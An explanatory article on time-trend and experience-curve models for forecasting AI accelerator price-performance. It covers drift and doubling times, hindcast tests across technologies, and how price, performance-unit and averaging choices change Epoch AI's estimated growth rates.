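# Learning-Curve Models for Forecasting AI Hardware Price-Performance

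## Accelerators, price-performance and the two basic learning-curve models

Learning-curve models are equations that relate the cost of a technology to time, or to how much of it has been made so far. Forecasters fit them to past costs and extend them into the future. The first came from the aircraft industry in the 1930s, and later work covers chemicals, solar panels, memory chips and beer. For AI hardware, the quantity to forecast is how much computation a dollar will buy.

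Most of that computation runs on accelerators, chips built for AI. Training or running a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and an accelerator does many of them at once. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

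Price-performance is computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar. It can improve even as chips get more expensive, so a chip's price alone is a poor guide to what computation costs. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but by Epoch AI's figures the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* tracks price-performance across all the accelerators purchased in each quarter and finds that it has grown about 49% a year since 2023. It measures performance as Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the number format.

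People who forecast AI development need this trend to convert a training budget in dollars into an amount of computation. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, hardware starts at about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per year per dollar, roughly what an H100 costing $40,000 delivers, and can improve up to a ceiling of 10²³. Forecasts from such a model of when cheap, capable AI will arrive depend heavily on how many years that improvement takes.

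Buyers have a more immediate interest in price-performance, because computing hardware and its use account for between 54% and 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found breakdowns. The hardware also ages quickly. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. If price-performance keeps growing at 49% a year, a company buying today will be competing 3.9 years from now with companies whose new chips do almost five times as much per dollar.

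Hardware progress affects export controls and rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If that threshold is a fixed number of operations, it covers cheaper projects as hardware improves. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, computation that costs $100 million today would cost about $14 million in five years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that proposed US policy changes could shrink the performance gap created by export controls from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. It also estimates that performance in 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the larger gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the smaller one about two and a half.

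### Logarithms, drift and doubling time

When a cost falls by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm falls in a straight line, so nearly all the work in this field uses the logarithm of cost. The average yearly change in that logarithm is called the drift. Cost per unit of performance is one divided by price-performance, so their drifts are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Take growth of 49% a year. The drift of price-performance is the natural logarithm of 1.49, or 0.399. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the drift:

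0.693 / 0.399 = 1.74 years

Epoch AI publishes the trend in three equivalent units: 1.49 times a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. If a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, a given amount of computation costs 1/1.49, or 67%, of what it did a year earlier, a fall of 33%.

A doubling time can also be converted to an annual growth rate. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar across chip generations has doubled roughly every 2.5 years over the longer period since the early 2010s. The drift is then 0.693/2.5 = 0.277, or growth of 32% a year. Over ten years, 32% annual growth compounds to a factor of 16, compared with 54 at 49%. The increase of five orders of magnitude in *GATE* would take about 42 years at the slower rate and 29 at the faster.

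### Extrapolating from time

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based his famous forecast on five data points for 1959 to 1964. Each point showed the number of components on a chip at which the cost per component was lowest. That number had been doubling every twelve months. Moore drew a line through the points and extended it to 1975, predicting 65,000 components on a chip.

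The time-trend model, or generalized Moore's law, applies the same idea to the cost of any technology. Cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

cost in year t = (cost in year 0) × e^(μt)

Here μ is the drift, a negative number if the technology is getting cheaper. Real costs never follow the formula exactly, so the model needs a noise term, and the choice of where to put it changes the forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out the two options. Write y(t) for the logarithm of cost in year t. The traditional version is a regression on the date:

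y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

Each year's cost is a point on a fixed line plus that year's own shock e(t), and the shock leaves no trace the year after. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In the random walk, each year's cost starts from the previous year's. Applying the equation repeatedly from year 0 gives y(0) + μt plus the sum of all shocks so far, so each shock permanently affects the level of cost. A regression forecast is a point on the fitted line, whereas a random-walk forecast adds the drift for each year ahead to the last observed cost.

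Suppose a unit of computation costs $100 in year 1 and $25 in year 2, and then a shortage pushes the cost up to $50 in year 3. Relative to year 1, the base-2 logarithms of these costs are 0, −2 and −1. The yearly changes are −2 and +1, so the random walk's estimated drift is −0.5, a fall of 29% a year. The regression line through the three points has the same slope, as it always does with three evenly spaced observations, so the two models' forecasts differ only in their starting point.

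| Year | Observed cost | Regression line | Random-walk forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $71 | |
| 2 | $25 | $50 | |
| 3 | $50 | $35 | |
| 4 | | $25 | $35 |
| 5 | | $18 | $25 |

The regression model forecasts that cost will halve in a single year, because the third observation lies well above the fitted line and the forecast returns to that line immediately. The random walk starts from $50 and lowers it by one year of progress at the usual rate. Its forecast then stays exactly one year behind the regression forecast.

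A forecast from the regression form can start well away from the last observed cost. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used this form to forecast the cost of solar electricity after it had risen for several years. Their forecast for the first year drops sharply below the last observation. They knew they could start from the last point instead, but kept the regression because earlier writers had presented the models that way and its errors were more stable. Farmer and Lafond later found the random walk, which starts from the last point, more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

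In a longer series, the two forms can also give different estimates of the drift. The average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last observations, because the ones in between cancel, while a regression slope uses all of them. The 49% in Epoch AI's series is a regression slope over twelve quarters. From its first to its last observation, the same series rises from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or only about 40% a year.

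The choice of model for accelerators depends on the kind of shock one expects. The regression assumes that a shock's effect fades, as it should after a temporary shortage of memory chips, but a lasting change in a dominant seller's profit margin would keep affecting prices.

### Extrapolating from cumulative production

The second basic model relates cost to cumulative output instead of time. It comes from a 1936 article by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who had begun studying how cost varied with quantity in 1922. Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright plotted cost against the aeroplane's sequence number on logarithmic scales and got a straight line. The evidence for this model was also thin, as one of Wright's series ended before the 150th aircraft and another before the 40th.

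The experience curve, or Wright's law, is the equation of that line:

cost = A × Z^(−w)

Z is cumulative production, A is the cost of the first unit, and w is a constant exponent. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−w). The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−w).

*Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gives the standard example from aircraft assembly. The fourth plane needed 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Engineers call this an 80% curve, which has a learning rate of 20% and an exponent of 0.32. Progress per plane slows because the 20% saving after the fourth plane takes four more planes, while the same saving after the fiftieth takes fifty more.

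Mishina fitted the curve to wartime production of the B-17 bomber at Boeing's main Seattle plant. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours for the first five production aircraft, in September 1941, to 15,316 hours in August 1944. The fitted exponent of 0.472 corresponds to a 27.9% fall in labour per airframe with each doubling of cumulative output.

In these studies, "cost" can mean the average cost of all the units made so far or the cost of each unit. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, explains that Wright's hypothesis concerned the average and that J. R. Crawford later restated it for each unit. In an example from GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a guide by the US government's audit office, the first ten units averaged $100 each and the first twenty averaged $90, so units eleven to twenty averaged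 $80. If average cost follows A × Z^(−w), then at large volumes the cost of the latest unit is close to (1 − w) × A × Z^(−w), which has the same exponent and therefore the same learning rate. Forecasts of hardware prices use current unit cost.

Wright's reasons why cost falls as cumulative output grows included workers becoming more proficient, fewer disruptive design changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina points out that Adam Smith had traced almost the same causes to the division of labour, which depends on the scale of production at any one time and not on experience. When output rises steadily, the effects of scale and experience are very hard to separate statistically. Phenomenal World's *Learning Curves* (2023) describes how the Boston Consulting Group, from the 1960s on, applied the learning curve to all of a firm's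 costs, including research and advertising.

Price-performance gains in accelerators come largely from new architectures, denser transistors and lower-precision arithmetic, which have little to do with workers getting faster at assembling a fixed design. An experience curve for accelerators therefore uses cumulative production as a proxy for research, investment and scale as well as practice. Causation may also run the other way, since people buy more computation when it gets cheaper. The curve could fit well under any of these explanations.

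### When the two models coincide

In 1979 Sahal noticed that the time trend and the experience curve can be the same model in different clothes. Suppose cost has drift μ and cumulative production grows exponentially at a logarithmic rate r:

cost = C × e^(μt) and Z = B × e^(rt)

The second equation gives the date as a function of production, t = ln(Z/B)/r. Putting this into the first gives

cost = C × (Z/B)^(μ/r)

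which is an experience curve with exponent

w = −μ/r

This is Sahal's identity: the exponent equals the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative production.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) provides the numbers to check this identity. It estimates the exponent by regressing yearly changes in log cost on yearly changes in log cumulative production, which is the random-walk counterpart of Wright's straight line. For transistors, over 38 years, log cost drifted by −0.498 a year and log cumulative production grew by 0.582 a year. The identity predicts an exponent of 0.498/0.582 = 0.86. The fitted exponent is 0.85, which gives a learning rate of about 44%. Cumulative production doubled about every fourteen months, and cost fell by a little under half in that time.

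| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly growth of log cumulative production | Exponent from the identity | Fitted exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Hard disk drives | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
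| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

The first four rows, computed from Lafond and colleagues' estimates, agree well. The agreement is worse for wind turbines, whose production growth was by far the most erratic of the five.

Part of this agreement is arithmetic. If cumulative production grew by exactly the same percentage every year, the fitted exponent would equal the ratio, whatever had made cost fall. Nagy and colleagues examined 62 technologies and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. This is partly because a running total smooths out good and bad years. For solar panels, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.202 for production and 0.133 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues also estimated production from before their records begin by assuming steady earlier growth, which builds in some of the regularity.

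If production grows exponentially, a technology that gets cheaper purely with time will fit an experience curve just as well as one that gets cheaper because of production. A high learning rate in such data is therefore not evidence that production causes the savings. The time-based and production-based models give different forecasts only if production growth changes from its past rate.

### Hindcasts, and why a good fit is not enough

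Both models usually fit past data well, so researchers can't use fit to decide how far to trust them. Instead, they use hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, using only earlier data, and checked against what followed.

Farmer and Lafond test the random walk by forecasting from each past year that has enough earlier data. For each starting year, they average the five most recent yearly changes in log cost to estimate the drift. They then project the cost from that year to every later year in the record and measure each error. The 38-year transistor record allows 32 starting years and 528 forecasts in all. These forecasts provide much less evidence than 528 independent tests would, because one unusual year distorts every forecast that spans it. This is a good reason to pool many technologies.

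Hindcasting guards against overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in its sample as well as the trend. Nagy and colleagues found a clear case among their six candidate models. The model, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combined the two basic models by giving cost both a time trend and an experience effect. It fitted the historical data well, but they dropped it from the comparison because its forecasts were so erratic.

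Sahal's identity explains the failure. When production grows exponentially, the date and the logarithm of cumulative production are nearly the same variable, so the data determine only their combined effect. The transistor record is about equally compatible with an exponent of 0.86 and no time trend, with a drift of −0.498 and no experience effect, and with an absurd mixture in which the exponent is 2 and cost would nearly double every year if production stood still. Small chance variations in the data then determine which of these estimates we get, and their forecasts diverge as soon as production growth changes.

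Offshore wind developers learned that a fitted cost trend can be unsafe to rely on for prediction. Wind turbine costs fell by nearly 40% in the six years to 2019, and Phenomenal World argues that developers who extrapolated from this had reason to leave part of their future costs unhedged. Some fixed their selling prices years before construction. But in Europe, the most mature market, construction costs have shown no pronounced trend since about 2018. For a project priced in 2019 without inflation adjustment, a 10% overrun in construction costs was enough to halve shareholders' returns. Developers cancelled more than 7 gigawatts of planned capacity in 2023.

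Hindcasts of the experience curve have an advantage over real forecasts. Lafond and colleagues, following common practice, gave the model the cumulative production that actually occurred after each starting date, whereas anyone using it to forecast future accelerator prices has to forecast production as well.

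## Choosing the price and performance measure

The models in the last section must be fitted to past figures, and the published series for accelerators differ. Even Epoch AI's own estimates of annual growth in price-performance have varied, from the equivalent of 33% in its 2022 estimate to about 30% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. Progress may have sped up, but the three estimates also use different units of performance, different prices and different ways of averaging over chips. The effect of each choice is easiest to see by starting from the 2026 estimate and changing one thing at a time.

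### Epoch AI's spending-weighted series

Epoch AI's 2026 study covers 24 accelerators over the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it divides all the performance sold by all the money spent:

price-performance = Σ (TPP × units) / Σ (price × units)

The sums include every chip sold that quarter. The result is the chips' average price-performance, weighted by each chip's share of spending. The inputs for the last quarter of 2025 were as follows, with the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

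| Chip | Share of spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 53% | 2.33 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 26% | 1.76 |
| Google TPU v6e | 3% | 5.88 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2% | 4.38 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1% | 1.00 |
| All others | 15% | 2.42 |

The weighted average is 2.32. The 49% trend fitted to the twelve quarterly averages has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The average grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. In the first quarter of 2025 it rose by 24%, mostly because the GB200's share of spending went from 20% to 47%, while the GB200 itself hardly changed. The series therefore reflects adoption as well as technical progress, and it lags behind the best new chips.

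The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same assumed prices.

Epoch AI prices each chip at its cost to the first owner of the computing power. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, that is the price outside customers paid, including the designer's profit margin. Google and Amazon built their chips mainly for their own data centres in this period, so Epoch AI uses what they paid their manufacturing partners, estimated from the cost of components plus the partner's margin. On that basis, a TPU v6e is nearly six times as good value as an H100. Epoch AI acknowledges that this method makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value than they would at the price an outside buyer would probably pay.

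This choice matters a great deal when comparing a TPU with an Nvidia GPU, but it hardly affects the trend. Fitting the same line to only the Nvidia chips named in Epoch AI's data gives 48% a year.

### Number formats

A chip can store a number in 32 bits (the format called FP32), 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. AI models tolerate low precision well, so developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and then, for a growing share of the work, to 8-bit. Since 2017 Nvidia has also built its data-centre chips with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply blocks of numbers, mostly in the shorter formats.

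A performance series in FP32 keeps the unit fixed, but it leaves out the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI workloads. In Epoch AI's table of chip specifications, FP32 throughput grows about fourfold from the V100 of 2017 to the B200 of 2024, or 22% a year, and 16-bit tensor-core throughput grows eighteenfold, or 54% a year. Between the H100 and the B200, FP32 throughput fell from 6.7 × 10¹³ to 6.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, while 16-bit tensor-core throughput more than doubled.

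The effect on price-performance is just as large. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 costs about 43% more than an H100 did in 2025. It does 2.5 times as much 16-bit tensor arithmetic but only 34% more FP32 arithmetic, so a dollar buys 76% more 16-bit tensor arithmetic but 6% less FP32 arithmetic. A forecaster using FP32 would conclude that price-performance had stalled when most of the growth in the 2026 series occurred.

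Counting operations in whatever format developers currently use has a different problem. The count roughly doubles whenever they switch to a format half as wide, and they can do that only a few times before they run out of bits.

TPP corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the bit width of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as wide leaves it unchanged. An H100 doing 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit has a TPP of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. Its 8-bit mode is twice as fast and has the same TPP.

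The correction fails when a designer speeds up one format more than the others. The GB200 and GB300 have the same 16-bit throughput, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, yet Epoch AI rates the GB300 32% higher per dollar. The advantage must come from a narrower format, in this case 4-bit. Counting only the GB300's 16-bit throughput lowers the fitted trend from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower figure is more appropriate for a developer who can't train in 4-bit arithmetic.

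### Peak and achieved throughput

TPP is also a peak figure from the specification sheet. Real programs run slower because the arithmetic circuits spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The fraction of peak performance that chips achieve changes as designers improve some parts of a chip faster than others, so using peak figures affects the measured trend in price-performance as well as its level.

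Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is the usual bottleneck when a model generates text. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total computing capacity grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022. The two series may not match exactly in dates and coverage, but they suggest that bandwidth per dollar has recently grown faster than computation per dollar.

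*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for inference, the running of trained models, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses that index to estimate that capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Because the same money bought both, the growth factor for inference per dollar was 1.8 times that for 8-bit operations per dollar.

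One can also time chips on real work instead of relying on their specifications. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports tests of Google's TPUv7 running the open model Qwen3.5 in 8-bit arithmetic. The TPU delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed recorded coding-agent sessions on Amazon's Trainium3. Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar of total ownership cost than every other accelerator they compared except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin.

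Such tests come closest to measuring what matters to a company serving a model, but it is hard to build a trend from them. A chip has no single score, because it can serve many users slowly or a few quickly, and the ranking of chips can change along that range. Software also keeps improving, so a series of throughput measurements mixes hardware progress with software progress. Google's new software for outside TPU customers was still in private beta when SemiAnalysis published its results, so the same chip may well score higher a year later.

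### Whose price, and for what

A TPUv7 has at least three prices: what Google pays its manufacturing partners, what a customer pays to buy the chip outright, and what a customer pays to rent it through Google's cloud. SemiAnalysis therefore calculates performance per dollar twice, once at Google's internal cost and once at the customer's. It reports that one customer, Anthropic, has committed to buying roughly 400,000 of the chips and renting about 600,000 more.

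A seller's margin affects the price-performance trend only if it changes, but the effect can then be large. Suppose performance per dollar of production cost grows 49% a year, and over three years the seller's margin rises from 50% to 75% of the price. The ratio of price to cost doubles, from 2 to 4. Performance per dollar of price then grows by a factor of 1.49 / 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.18 a year, or 18%, even though performance per dollar of cost still grows 49%.

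Most accelerators have no single list price, so Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported deals, order values and executives' statements. It gives the H100 a separate price for each year, falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but uses one price for every other chip, so the series misses any later discounts on those chips.

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) bases its estimate of about 30% a year on server prices. Epoch AI divides the price of a complete Nvidia server holding eight GPUs by eight, so the result includes the cost of the other processors and the connections between chips. That is closer to what a data-centre builder pays. This method gives the same growth rate as the bare chip price if the chip's share of the server's cost stays constant, and a slower one if everything else takes a growing share.

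An hourly rental price covers the chip, the server, the electricity, the building and the provider's profit. It gives operations per dollar, whereas a purchase price gives operations *per second* per dollar. Converting between them requires assumptions about how long the chip will last and how busy it will be. An H100 bought for $26,000 and used for four years at 40% of its peak 16-bit throughput does about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, excluding the cost of the server and power. At a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour and the same 40%, a dollar buys 0.7 × 10¹⁸. Rents also respond immediately to shortages, so the rent for a given chip can rise with no change in the technology, as it did in 2026.

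The last choice is how to adjust for inflation. The 2026 series grows by 49% a year with the adjustment and by 45% in nominal dollars. Epoch AI used the US consumer price index, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Our World in Data debated the choice and picked consumer prices because they capture what else the money could have bought. The 2024 estimate used a producer price index for the data industry. Using an index of computing prices would be a mistake, because it would cancel out the progress that the series is meant to show.

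### Which chips to average

A forecaster can follow the best chip on sale, count every chip once, or weight chips by what buyers spend on them. Epoch AI's 2026 data allow a rough comparison for the Nvidia chips listed by name, from the first quarter to the last:

| Method | Start | End | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip on sale | 0.80 | 2.33 | 48% |
| Weighted by spending | 0.75 | 2.13 | 46% |
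| Each chip counted once | 0.72 | 1.70 | 37% |

The simple average lags because it gives the ageing H100 the same weight as the GB300 in the final quarter, although the H100 made up about 1% of all spending. The choice of measure also affects the level of price-performance. The TPU v6e, the best value in the dataset, offers about two and a half times the spending-weighted average, but most buyers couldn't get it at that price.

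### How much of the difference is definitional

Epoch AI's 2022 study merged two existing datasets into one of 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. It counted each model once, whatever its sales, and measured FP32 operations per second per dollar. It makes no mention of adjusting for inflation. Its main results, with 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time, were these:

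| GPUs included | Number | Doubling time in years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% |
| Those with 16-bit data, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 (1.69 to 3.62) | 35% |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% |

Here the best chips improved more slowly than the rest, the opposite of the recent Nvidia pattern. The GPUs used in machine learning improved faster, but the study preferred the 2.5-year figure because the faster rate may only reflect researchers spending more over time to get better GPUs. The spending-weighted series has the same problem, since part of its growth comes from buyers moving to better chips.

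Number format had little effect on the doubling time in that study but a large effect in earlier work. In Bergal's 2019 analysis, which the 2022 study tabulates, the doubling time was 4.4 years in FP32, 3.0 in FP16 and 1.8 in FP16 with fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. The 2022 study attributes the last figure to a sample of only nine GPUs.

Two adjustments account for about 10 of the 16 percentage points between 33% and 49%. US consumer prices rose about 2% a year from 2006 to 2021, so adjusting for inflation raises the 2022 figure from 33% to about 35%. Keeping only the GPUs used in machine learning raises it to about 43%. The remaining six points or so could come from the number format, the spending weights and any real acceleration. The 43% is uncertain because it rests on only 26 GPUs, and the confidence interval for their growth runs from 25% to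 57% before the inflation adjustment.

Conversely, applying the 2022 study's FP32 measure to the recent chips would remove most of the growth since 2023, as the GB200 shows. Definitions could therefore explain the entire difference between the two headline figures, so that difference is poor evidence that hardware progress has sped up. Applying the 2026 method to earlier years can't settle the matter, because Epoch AI's sales data are too sparse before 2023.

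Our World in Data's series, the easiest to find, shows FP32 performance per 2024 dollar at purchase prices for GPUs that were designed for machine learning or used to train models with more than a billion parameters. This makes it useful for studying long-term trends. However, Our World in Data notes that modern training uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic, so the series is a poor guide to what current chips offer.

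### The price of a benchmark score

Some widely quoted estimates of how fast the cost of AI is falling are far higher than any of these, because they measure something else. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They multiplied the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. They then regressed the logarithm of that cost on the date and the score, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

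At a fixed score, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9. For software engineering tasks the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it came from 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. The paper's summary figure is a decline of 5 to 10 times a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, and describe this as six times faster than the fall in the cost of computation. Their ratio is consistent with a comparison of drifts, since the natural logarithm of 13 is 2.56, which is 6.4 times the drift of 0.399 in Epoch AI's hardware series.

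Hardware accounts for only part of such a decline. Developers have also found ways to get the same answers from smaller models and fewer operations, and competition has reduced the profit margins of companies that sell access. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They used only models that anyone can download and run, reasoning that competition keeps the prices of these models near cost, and found that the cost of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year. They divided this by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms.

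The 1.43 comes from treating a gain in performance per dollar as an equal percentage fall in cost. Rahman found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which divides the cost of computation by 1.30. Gundlach and colleagues read this as a 30% fall in cost, which divides it by 1/0.70, or 1.43. The algorithmic factor is 3.5 with 1.30 and 3.1 with the 2026 trend of 1.49. It drops to about 2.3 with the near-doubling for new purchases from mid-2024, although that is too low for providers who still run many older chips. In every case, software accounts for more of the overall fall than hardware.

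AI bills can rise even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls. In the same data, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models were bigger and generated much longer reasoning.

### Matching the measure to the question

The price and performance measures should fit the decision that the forecast will inform. Performance should be in units of the work the buyer will run, price should be what the buyer will pay, and the average should cover the chips available to them.

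| Question | Performance | Price | Average over |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much training will a fixed budget buy? | Operations in the training format, at the expected utilisation | Whole servers plus running costs, or rent | Chips the buyer can get |
| How fast is the industry's new hardware improving? | TPP | Purchase price, adjusted for inflation | All sales, weighted by spending |
| What will it cost Google to expand its own capacity? | Throughput on Google's workloads | Procurement and running costs | TPUs |
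| What will it cost to serve a particular model? | Measured tokens per second at the required speed | Ownership cost or rent | Chips that run the model well |
| When will a task be cheap enough to automate? | A fixed score on that kind of task | What providers charge | The cheapest model that reaches the score |

The starting level and the growth rate should also use the same definition of price and performance. A forecaster who lowers today's rental price at the rate of the purchase-price series assumes, usually without saying so, that providers' margins and the cost of power per operation will fall in step with chip prices. A forecast that starts from the price of a benchmark score shouldn't add a separate allowance for better algorithms, because that price already includes them.

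## Out-of-sample tests across technologies

Epoch AI's spending-weighted series covers only twelve quarters, far too few to show whether a time trend or an experience curve better forecasts accelerator price-performance. Many older technologies have records of a decade or more, so researchers have compared forecasting models on those instead.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, sorts the usual curves into exponential trends, experience curves and S-curves, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. None of the tests described here compared all three.

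### Alberth's twelve technologies

Alberth ran an early test in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, a Cambridge working paper whose journal version appeared in 2008. He collected price records for twelve technologies, including gas turbines, solar panels, memory chips, laser diodes, Brazilian ethanol and the Ford Model T. For each one, he fitted an experience curve to the first two data points and forecast the price after one to six more doublings of cumulative production. Then he added a data point and repeated the process. This gave up to 130 forecasts at one doubling ahead, but only gas turbines, solar panels, memory chips and laser diodes had records long enough to test forecasts at six doublings.

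The forecasts were close to right on average when Alberth measured errors in logarithms, with a mean error at six doublings of about 0.07 in base-2 logarithms, or 5%. That is small compared with the 74% price fall that a 20% learning rate produces over six doublings, but it measures only bias, because forecasts that are far too high cancel ones that are far too low. For ethanol, Alberth also forecast the total extra spending needed before it matched the price of petrol. Those forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten until about 70% of the spending had happened.

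A forecast that is unbiased in logarithms underestimates the average price in dollars. If the true price is equally likely to be double the forecast or half of it, the logarithmic errors cancel, but the average price is 1.25 times the forecast. Alberth found this bias in his data, and it got worse at longer horizons. A budget that treats the median forecast of hardware cost as the expected cost will therefore be too low on average.

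Alberth also tried giving recent data more weight, which would help if learning rates shift over time. This weighting generally reduced bias but increased the spread of the errors, so the results don't settle whether to discard old prices.

Alberth's working paper tests only the experience curve. The journal version compares it with a time trend, and Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth found the experience curve "vastly superior". Two later comparisons with several times as many technologies found almost no difference between the two models.

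### Six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas from the literature. In the table, y is unit cost, t is the year, q is that year's production, and x is cumulative production through that year. The forecaster estimates the constants a, b and c from past data.

| Model | Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | log y = at + b | Time |
| Wright | log y = a log x + b | Cumulative production |
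| Lagged Wright | log y = a log(x − q) + b | Cumulative production up to the year before |
| Goddard | log y = a log q + b | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (SKC) | log y = a log q + c log(x − q) + b | This year's production and all earlier production |
| Nordhaus | log y = at + c log x + b | Time and cumulative production |

Goddard's formula is a theory of economies of scale, in which a large factory has low unit costs regardless of its age. It differs most from Wright's law when production falls. If an industry makes 100, 200 and 400 units in its first three years and 200 in the fourth, cumulative production still rises from 700 to 900, so Wright's law predicts a further fall in cost. Goddard's formula predicts that cost will return to its level in year two. Production rarely fell much in the 62 records, so they provide only a weak test of this difference.

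The records covered chemicals, energy, hardware and a few other products, and ran for 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted the formulas to all the earlier data and forecast each later year. They dropped the Nordhaus model because its forecasts were erratic, which left 37,745 forecast errors to compare.

Simply averaging those errors would be misleading. Errors grow with the horizon, overlapping forecasts share shocks, and some technologies are much harder to forecast than others. Nagy and colleagues therefore took the square root of the size of each logarithmic error, because that quantity grew roughly in a straight line with the horizon, and fitted one equation to all of them:

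expected root error = (α + A) + (β + B) × (years ahead)

Each forecasting formula has its own α and β, which are the same for every technology. Each technology has its own A and B, which express how much harder or easier that technology is to forecast than average. Nagy and colleagues treated A and B as random draws from a common distribution, so they needed only 16 free parameters instead of 620. They also allowed errors to be correlated when forecasts had nearby starting or target years.

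For the five remaining formulas, α lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028. Taking 0.175 and 0.026 as typical and converting back from base-10 logarithms gives these errors:

| Years ahead | Root error | Typical error in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.44 | A factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.70 | A factor of 3 |

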